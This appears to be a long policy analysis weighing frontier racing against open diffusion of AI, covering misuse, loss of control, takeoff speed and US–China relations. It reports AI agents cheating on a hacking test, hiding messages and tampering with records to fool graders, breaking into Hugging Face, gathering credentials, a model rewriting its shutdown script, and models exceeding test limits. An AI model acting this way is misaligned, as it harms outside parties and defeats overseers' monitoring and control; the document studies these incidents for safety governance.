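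The chances also aren't equal, because most people who download a model don't want to hurt anyone. If 990 of the 1,000 actors are harmless and the other ten each have a 0.1% chance, the total is back to about 1%. But if those ten each have a 10% chance, the total is about 65%, even though the average across all 1,000 is still 0.1%.

Download counts are therefore a poor measure of danger. A hosted service could add millions of ordinary users with little effect on the risk, as long as the provider catches the few dangerous ones, while a single open release reaches all the dangerous users at once. Developers can use a buffer to keep n in the formula small for a few months, but the benefit lasts only if defenders use that time to lower p.

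### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Evidence from that autumn gives the warning some support.

Attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee writes that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for AI-driven security testing, running on a DeepSeek model. The committee wants Americans to stop depending on Chinese models, so it had reason to pick this example. But DeepSeek's models were well behind the best open-weight models at hacking, so a cheap model with good tools was apparently enough to carry out the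 attacks.

Many hospitals and local utilities have weaker security than a large bank. An attack on one of them could kill people, whereas bank break-ins are a familiar crime and fall far short of a catastrophe.

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and generally favours open models, pointed out that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 after more than a month. He thought this weakened the case for banning open weights. By the end of the month, after a run of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October", he was reconsidering his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He took the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, and expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

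Discovering more flaws does not necessarily lead to more attacks, since defenders find many of them. But if the number of discovered flaws doubled and attackers kept exploiting the same share, security teams would have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with.

### Biology

The open-weight lag matters most for biological weapons, where the evidence is much thinner. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols, and troubleshooting failed experiments. These tests measure knowledge and advice, so they don't show that a novice with a model could carry out the work. But without a model, a novice would need an experienced colleague to help with troubleshooting.

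AISI warns against applying its figure for the lag in hacking to other abilities. CAISI's figure of six months for GLM-5.2's overall capabilities is a better but still rough guide. If that lag holds for biology, open-weight models will match the biology knowledge of today's best closed models by the middle of 2027, and will have the weaker refusals described earlier.

Six months is a short time to prepare for an engineered pandemic. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but the measures Toner suggests, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, take years. So governments would need to act on a forecast, well before the first dangerous model exists. Toner thinks that point has already passed for help with known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was on the cusp of meaningfully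 helping novices create them.

Attackers who run a model on their own computers are also hard to notice. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that, because capable models can run locally, monitoring AI use can no longer detect misuse for biological and other weapons. This is slightly overstated while the largest models still need rented hardware, but it will become more accurate as smaller models improve.

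Some biological tools may never have had much of a buffer. Pilz and colleagues note that the first version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. University laboratories can afford to build specialised models of that size, including ones that predict how a virus interacts with its host. A national lead at the frontier or controls on advanced chips would do little to delay such models.

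## Does misuse come from diffusion and loss of control from racing?

Either strategy could lead to misuse or to loss of control, so a government can't choose between them just by deciding which catastrophe it fears more. The risks can seem to divide neatly between the strategies because attacks with cheap open-weight models, a form of misuse, get easier as AI spreads, while arguments against racing are mostly about losing control of the most capable models.

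| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | A thief steals an advanced model, or a government or small group uses one to seize power | A developer loses control of a very capable model, perhaps before releasing it |
| **Diffusion** | Criminals or terrorists use a cheap model to cause mass harm | People run AI agents without the safeguards that would keep them in check |

The attacks on South Korean banks and the weak refusals of open-weight models are fairly good evidence that diffusion leads to misuse, though so far on a small scale. The evidence is more mixed on whether diffusion leads to loss of control, and on whether racing leads to misuse or loss of control.

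### What happened at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence on loss of control comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It traces the incident to May, when the company was training research models it didn't plan to release. OpenAI intended many of the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another on an internal software service and to reach the internet through it. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't realise that agents were using it to communicate. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and hacking tests resumed.

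By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack software to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began looking for help elsewhere, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring detected them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

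The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how to trick the grader. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the grader, including by tampering with records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

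OpenAI thinks its training was partly responsible. In one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts, and the training rewarded this. Agents also picked up goals from each other. One had doubts about attacking an outside company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others read the board, decided the attack was wrong and left.

Nobody had told these agents to seek power, and most seem to have been pursuing only a better score. But some began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. People who worry about loss of control have long expected systems to acquire power this way, as a means to some other goal. The July agents were still far from uncontrollable, since OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the main model's weights once it understood what was happening.

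The outside investigation has important limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, one week of an incident that lasted almost ten weeks. Platformer reports that they had six days, but also points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish nearly so much detail. The investigators took no payment and saw the agents' raw reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked, so the evidence on that question comes mainly from the company itself.

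### How much of this was due to racing?

Some of the failures seem to have come from haste. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had weeks to act. The company already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. A developer under less pressure might have fixed these problems first, although OpenAI doesn't say that competition was why it hadn't.

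But organisations that aren't racing have made similar mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers intended in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

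Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems in four earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

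People disagree about how much to blame the models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The configuration error matters because a model that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. But it can't explain the British tests, where nobody had connected the model to the internet by mistake.

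It seems that racing produces capable models sooner and leaves less time to notice their faults, and that a slower developer would still face much the same faults. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports the view that the problem is wider than one company. METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in the first half of 2026 that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

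### Low risk, mainly because the models are limited

Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training.

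The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light because it relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

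Their reason for thinking the risk is low is a bad one to rely on for long, because a frontier-first strategy aims to make models more capable. The margin may already be shrinking. Anthropic gave METR much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

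### Losing control of a downloaded model

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its main open-weight model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the result, and that DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These terms were unusually good, and gave Concordia AI more freedom than the reviewers of Anthropic's misalignment claims had. But Concordia AI saw much less of the model's development than those reviewers did, because it could only send the model requests and study the responses.

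The testers covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. They ran the model with and without guardrails, their term for protections added around a model, and compared it with its April predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points.

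As noted earlier, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A hosted service with guardrails would therefore have been considerably safer than a private copy without them, but still far from perfectly safe.

Neither percentage predicts how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of test, and a model that does so may behave better than usual or go along with the scenario. The gap between the two percentages is probably more informative than either alone, since the model could recognise the test in both conditions. Resisting shutdown is also much less dangerous in a model that lacks other dangerous abilities, and Concordia AI found that this one had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

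More capable open-weight models would be a bigger worry. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they lacked most of the protections its customers get. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into the systems around it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model would have to build such protections themselves. OpenAI expects open-source models to match the July agents' abilities soon.

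A downloaded model would probably do less damage, for two reasons. The agents that did most of the damage in July used enormous computing power, and few users could afford to run 1,200 agents for days. Open-weight models also lag behind the frontier, so developers may discover a fault in a closed model first.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model is more likely to come from the company's own use of the model than from customers' use. This is plausible for a hosted model, because employees use the newest models first and can give them access to the company's research, but it provides little reassurance about open-weight models.

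Diffusion can also turn misuse into loss of control. An agent that a criminal sets to break into one company may move on to others, as OpenAI's agents did. The criminal would have no security team to notice this and little reason to call for help.

### Misuse by thieves, governments and small groups

Frontier models are a target for theft. Aschenbrenner and Brundage both doubt that American laboratories could keep out a determined state, and the July incident gives some reason to agree. If agents that were only trying to cheat on a test could gain control of an OpenAI research cluster, a foreign intelligence service that wanted a model's weights could plausibly do the same. The stolen model might also be more dangerous than the public version, because developers run some internal models with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the attack.

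Paying customers can misuse a frontier model too. In a reply defending Anthropic's record, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This suggests that would-be attackers try hosted frontier models, and that a provider able to see their requests can stop at least some of them.

Filters do not protect against misuse by the people who control them. A head of government, a general or a company's chief executive might use obedient AI to take power without needing willing soldiers and officials. Internationally, Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could end the system of independent states and put itself at the top.

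Racing makes it more likely that a government or company will use AI to seize power. Secrecy means that fewer people know what a model can do. One project may have a model that nobody else can match, and talk of a national emergency gives leaders an excuse to bypass the usual checks. No government or company has yet seized power with AI, so the case for this risk depends on reasoning about incentives. Diffusion would probably reduce the risk by giving other countries and institutions comparable systems, but it wouldn't remove it, because an adoption-first state could put AI throughout its own police and army.

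Some dangers of racing are neither misuse nor loss of control. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race could lead states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. If an automated system launched missiles because it misread a crisis, millions could die even though nobody had misused the system and it had no aims of its own.

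### When alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment research often doesn't reduce the risks of misuse and loss of control together. They think misaligned general AI could cause a catastrophe, and that aligned AI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. If alignment means that an AI reliably does what the people in charge of it want, it makes the AI more useful to them whatever their aims. A would-be dictator, for example, would gain little from an army of AI agents that ignored orders or cheated on their tasks.

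A developer could try to build an AI that refuses to help with mass harm no matter who asks, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid adding to misuse risk. But they argue that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly do add to it. They therefore emphasize robustness against attack, control methods that work even if an AI is misaligned, and above all good governance.

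OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident illustrates the problem. The company is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within the limits of their task. This should make a repeat of the July incident less likely, but it would also make the models more dependable tools for the company's leaders, or for a government that took over the company. Training models to have their own ethical limits would protect better against misuse by either. Some agents refused to attack Hugging Face, which suggests that this can work to some extent. But a model that refuses orders on ethical grounds might also refuse a legitimate correction if its ethics were slightly wrong.

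The trade-off is worse for open-weight models. A user who removes a model's refusals may keep most of what made it reliable, so a developer that improves both before release can't be sure the refusals will still be there to stop an attacker. Better alignment would still protect the many users who mean no harm, such as a hospital whose agents must not delete records.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a good reason not to treat alignment as the only problem. It is a weak reason to do less alignment work, since few people would choose an unreliable AI just because it might also be unreliable for a dictator.

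### Comparing the dangers

The four combinations differ in how much harm they could do, how much warning people would get, and whether anyone could undo the harm. These are rough judgements, and better evidence could change any of them.

| Danger | Possible scale | Likely warning | Chance of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing and loss of control | Human extinction at worst | Some incidents so far, but a capable model might hide its faults | Good while models are limited, perhaps none later |
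| Racing and misuse | Conquest or a lasting dictatorship, possibly with mass killing | Political signs, though plotters would hide their plans | Poor if rulers no longer need human support |
| Diffusion and misuse | Millions of deaths or more from an engineered pandemic | Good for hacking, possibly none for biology | Survivors could rebuild, but nobody can recall the model |
| Diffusion and loss of control | Probably limited with today's open models, larger if vital services depend on them | Many small failures, which users may not report | Harder with every copy and every service that relies on it |

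Warning is the hardest of these to judge. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training in response. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators agrees that it was a major warning but thinks it might be the last. This is a personal opinion, and the later incidents at OpenAI give some reason to expect more warnings. But a warning is useful only if people recognise it, and OpenAI missed the signs in May. If models get better at recognising tests, future signs may be harder to see.

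Whether harm is reversible depends heavily on where the model is. OpenAI could isolate the weights of its research model because it had the only legitimate copies, but nobody could do this with a downloaded model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers reversible and irreversible threats from its own models separately, which makes sense because a company can rely on learning from mistakes only if it can recover from them.

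To decide which danger to deal with first, a government needs to consider how many people each could kill as well as how likely each is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills ten million people and a 1% chance of one that kills all eight billion. The first is ten times as likely, but its expected death toll is one million, compared with 80 million for the second. Anyone who also cares about future generations would give extinction even more weight, because the survivors of the smaller disaster could still have descendants.

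Early warning can also reverse the ranking of two dangers. If one starts with a 10% risk but early incidents let governments prevent nine out of ten of the later disasters, its risk falls to about 1%. A danger that starts at 3% and gives no useful warning stays at 3%, so it may deserve attention first.

A 10% chance that a particular project loses control of a superintelligence isn't directly comparable with a 2% annual chance of a pandemic caused by terrorists. The project might fail only once, but terrorists could try again every year, and a constant 2% annual chance adds up to about 45% over 30 years. People could also improve their defences after a failed or limited attack, whereas they might not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligence.

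The comparison depends partly on values. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether a permanent dictatorship in which most people survive is worse than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest free. People who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about which strategy is safer.

Policies also change several of these probabilities at once. Keeping weights closed makes it harder for terrorists to use the best models, but leaves more power with the few people who control them. Publishing weights spreads that power, but means no one can withdraw a faulty model. A government therefore has to estimate how a policy would change all four dangers, including those usually blamed on the other strategy.

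## How takeoff speed changes the balance

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months, and the biggest worries are racing and loss of control. In a slow takeoff, which lasts many years, misuse, society's resilience and whose AI the world adopts matter more. Both rules have exceptions, several of which depend on how easily a follower can copy the leader.

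### Speed and timing

People often confuse takeoff speed with timelines, which are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Human-level AI could arrive in 2028 and then improve slowly for 20 years, or it could arrive in 2045 and become superintelligent within six months. In the second case governments would have longer to prepare but much less time to correct a mistake once takeoff began.

Many well-known forecasts are about dates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast does not specify how long the successor would take to train or how much better it would be.

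*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasts METR collected in August 2025 on whether the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave it 8%. These forecasts don't contradict Clark's.

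### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI can do AI research. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model can then help find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips. Their answer depends on three quantities:

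- how strongly algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how strongly research effort grows when models become more capable
- how strongly models improve when algorithms do

If the three factors multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates by itself. If the product is less than 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

Past data suggest that the first quantity is about 1 and the third about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers came to report that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9%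 a point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

By this estimate, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026. The engineers probably overstated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower. But 9% is an average over a period when the gains were growing, so the newest models may be closer to the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

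The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that measurements like these can settle the question, because the loop could strengthen or weaken later. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) emphasises the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the loop. He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double computing speeds. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. In theory, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

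But if each doubling took at least three months, speed would be only 32 times its starting level after four years, though it would still grow 16-fold each year after that. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely because designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the technology that makes today's best chips could take decades.

At Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a similar loop in which AI systems repeatedly shorten their own training time. Ord notes that they don't expect this to continue indefinitely. Eth and Davidson's estimates from historical data, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, suggest that past algorithmic progress was not enough to sustain an acceleration on its own. An explosion would need the extra research that AI could supply.

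### What could slow the loop

Work that only humans can do could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 90% of research 100 times faster and humans did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go only about nine times faster overall. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. A developer in a hurry could remove this bottleneck by reviewing less, so racing could make a takeoff both faster and more dangerous.

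Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Thousands of AI researchers with good ideas would still have to share a limited number of chips. There is also evidence that new algorithms have helped most in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms would bring smaller and smaller gains once computing power stopped growing.

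The physical economy changes even more slowly. New chip factories and power lines take years to build, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Adoption is also slow. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

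AI research could therefore accelerate while most of the economy changed much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest at tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. A computer can also quickly check whether a hacking attempt worked, so even a narrow acceleration could make cyberattacks much more dangerous.

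### What the leading developers report

AI already does a large share of the coding at the leading developers, though rarely without human involvement. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, close to the share that Claude writes at Anthropic. But only 11.9% of Google's code changes went through with very little human interaction.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August but handled no measured part of it fully autonomously.

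Claude has improved fastest at experiments with a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose moments when humans had done badly, the results show that Claude improved, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

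In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, humans chose the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method worked less well on full-size models.

METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, and earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. A government that waited for full automation before acting might therefore act too late.

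*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers divided on the timing, the risks and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews sceptics' objections, including diminishing returns and the difficulty of evaluating improvements. Early experiments give both objections some support. Huxiu describes a medium-sized model that rewrote its own weights and kept improving for eight rounds, but the same method either had no effect on smaller models or damaged them. In another study, checking the results accounted for at least three-quarters of the cost.

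There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and much weaker evidence that this will become an explosion. But a takeoff could be dangerous without being explosive. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times faster and then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### What happens to a five-month lead

Suppose a leader is five months ahead when AI makes the leader's progress ten times faster. Five months later, the leader has made progress that would take 50 months at today's pace. The follower has only just reached the leader's old position, so it is now 50 months behind at that pace. The gap after that depends on whether the follower can speed up or copy the leader.

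| What the follower does | Gap after 5 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at today's pace | 50 months of progress | 113 months |
| Speeds up tenfold after 5 months, when it reaches the leader's old position | 50 months | 50 months |
| Speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader | 5 months | 5 months |
| Steals the leader's model after 5 months, then progresses five times as fast as today | None | 35 months |

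The same gap could also give the leader very different amounts of time for safety work, depending on the follower's pace. If the leader stopped after five months, a follower still moving at today's pace would need more than four years to catch up, while one that had just sped up tenfold would need only five months. A fast takeoff can therefore turn a small lead into a huge advantage in capability without giving the leader any more time for safety work.

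Many countries would be slow followers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves and development still takes enormous amounts of energy, chips and money.

### Which dangers matter more at each speed

A fast takeoff gives countries a strong reason to race beforehand. If progress sped up tenfold, a country that started a month late would be behind by ten months of progress at today's pace. A three-month test would also seem harder to accept, because it would hold up 30 months of such progress. A developer that was willing to wait three months in 2026 might refuse during a takeoff, when a test would matter much more.

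A fast takeoff would also make loss of control more likely. METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and in a fast takeoff that could change within months. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones. Ord adds that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that came after it.

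Adoption would make much less difference in a fast takeoff. A hospital that took a year to choose and install an AI system would end up with one that was behind the frontier by ten years of progress at today's pace. Selling AI to most of the world's hospitals would give a country little protection against a rival with a superintelligence, or against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

In a slow takeoff, a five-month lead stays at five months, and rivals can keep up without risking everything on the next model. Developers can study several generations of AI before they build one that would be impossible to correct. Attackers would also have many years to use models that were dangerous but far from superintelligent, so misuse would account for more of the total risk. Defences that are slow to build, such as disease monitoring and better vaccines, would be much more valuable.

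It would also matter whose AI people adopted, because widely used models could stay in service for years. If most of the world ran models with weak safeguards, attackers would have easy access to them throughout that time. Wide use of well-protected models could make accidents less common, though it wouldn't stop a terrorist from downloading a less protected one.

### Exceptions

A fast takeoff doesn't guarantee that the leader will stay ahead, because a successful theft could immediately erase the gap. Theft would also become more tempting. In the example above, stealing the leader's model at the start would save the follower five months of work, but stealing it five months later would save 50. A thief with fewer chips would start falling behind again, as in the last row of the table, but it might already have enough capability to cause a catastrophe.

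A slow takeoff can still lead to loss of control if developers spend the whole period racing. Suppose they build ten generations of powerful AI, each with a 1% chance of escaping control. The total risk is nearly 10%, higher than that of one sudden jump with a 5% chance of disaster. A slow takeoff is safer only if developers use the extra time to reduce the danger from each generation.

Misuse can also get worse in a fast takeoff, even if it accounts for a smaller share of the total risk. If open-weight developers sped up tenfold too, downloadable models would improve as much in five months as they otherwise would in 50. Defenders couldn't build new vaccine factories in that time, and many hospitals would still be fixing software flaws that earlier models had found. Better tools might also make models already downloaded more dangerous. The leader's AI might design vaccines and software patches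 much faster, but people would still have to make the vaccines and install the patches.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, describe eight possible worlds in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds come from combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman thus give the ease of catching up as much weight as the pace of progress.

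| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | An arms race, with loss of control as a central danger |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | A large American lead, with room to slow down alone |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Rapid spread of dangerous AI, so resilience matters most |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | A brief American lead, and a stronger case for holding back |
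| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | A long race, with more concern about misuse than loss of control |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead, with time to work on safety |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI, perhaps with safe versions of key systems released openly |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | A contest over adoption, with open-source models dominant |

Changing either of the first two answers can change which danger matters most. Worlds 1 and 3 both have superintelligence and a racing China, but in World 1 the United States can try to protect a lead, while in World 3 it has to prepare for many others to get the same technology. Worlds 1 and 5 differ only in whether superintelligence is possible, and the main concern shifts from loss of control in World 1 to misuse in World 5. A government could therefore know that takeoff will be fast and still not know whether to focus on guarding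 laboratories or strengthening hospitals.

In World 4, rivals could quickly copy a superintelligence but aren't yet trying to build one. This is a good case against a pure frontier-first strategy, because the United States might create the danger by going first. Sullivan and Feldman think holding back would be more attractive in this world, but still risky, because China could race in secret or another country could get ahead.

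Sullivan and Feldman's first question is not quite about takeoff speed, because AI could progress steadily to superintelligence over 20 years. That would produce a long race like World 5 and eventually the dangers of Worlds 1 and 3. The answers to their three questions also affect one another. For example, they expect China to start racing almost immediately if America reached superintelligence, so Worlds 2 and 4 might not last long.

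The events of 2026 suggest that catching up is fairly easy, at least in hacking, where open-weight models were only a few months behind. It could become harder in a fast takeoff if the leader stopped selling its best models, or if followers lacked the chips to automate their own research. Government policy on chips, security and open weights can also affect how easy it is to catch up.

### Risk by strategy and speed

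The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that copying the leader is possible but takes some effort, and that at least one other country is working at the frontier. If copying were very easy, misuse risks would be higher throughout the table, and a frontier-first country would gain much less from its lead.

| Strategy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | **Loss of control: moderate.** Haste could last for decades, but early failures would give warnings. **Misuse: moderate**, mainly through theft and copying. | **Loss of control: very high.** Developers would have little time to find faults. **Misuse: high**, because the leader could use its advantage to seize power. |
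| Adoption-first, mainly hosted models | **Loss of control: low to moderate**, rising if vital services come to depend on faulty systems. **Misuse: low to moderate** while providers can cut off attackers. | **Loss of control: high**, mostly because of frontier developers in other countries. **Misuse: moderate**, because providers could still restrict access. |
| Adoption-first, mainly open weights | **Loss of control: low to moderate**, though nobody could withdraw a faulty model. **Misuse: high at first**, then lower if governments build defences. | **Loss of control: high**, mostly because of frontier developers in other countries. **Misuse: very high** if open models keep up, because defences would not be ready. |

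## What each strategy does to the chance of US–China agreement

The most important question for diplomacy, of the three Sullivan and Feldman ask, is whether China is racing to build superintelligence. If it isn't, China would lose little by promising not to build it, and the United States would have less to fear from slowing down. If it is, each side would want to inspect the other closely before giving anything up.

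### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published plans suggest that it isn't racing to build artificial general intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the "AI+" initiative never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but contains only a pledge to "explore development paths" for it. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are all general-purpose technologies in Ding's sense.

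Actions are better evidence than documents, since a secret project wouldn't appear in a published plan. A serious state effort to build superintelligence would have to pool scarce chips under central control, and Transformer finds no concerted move to do this. By mid-2026 China was using a cluster of 100,000 domestic processors. Such an effort would need a facility like this, but a single cluster is weak evidence that the effort exists.

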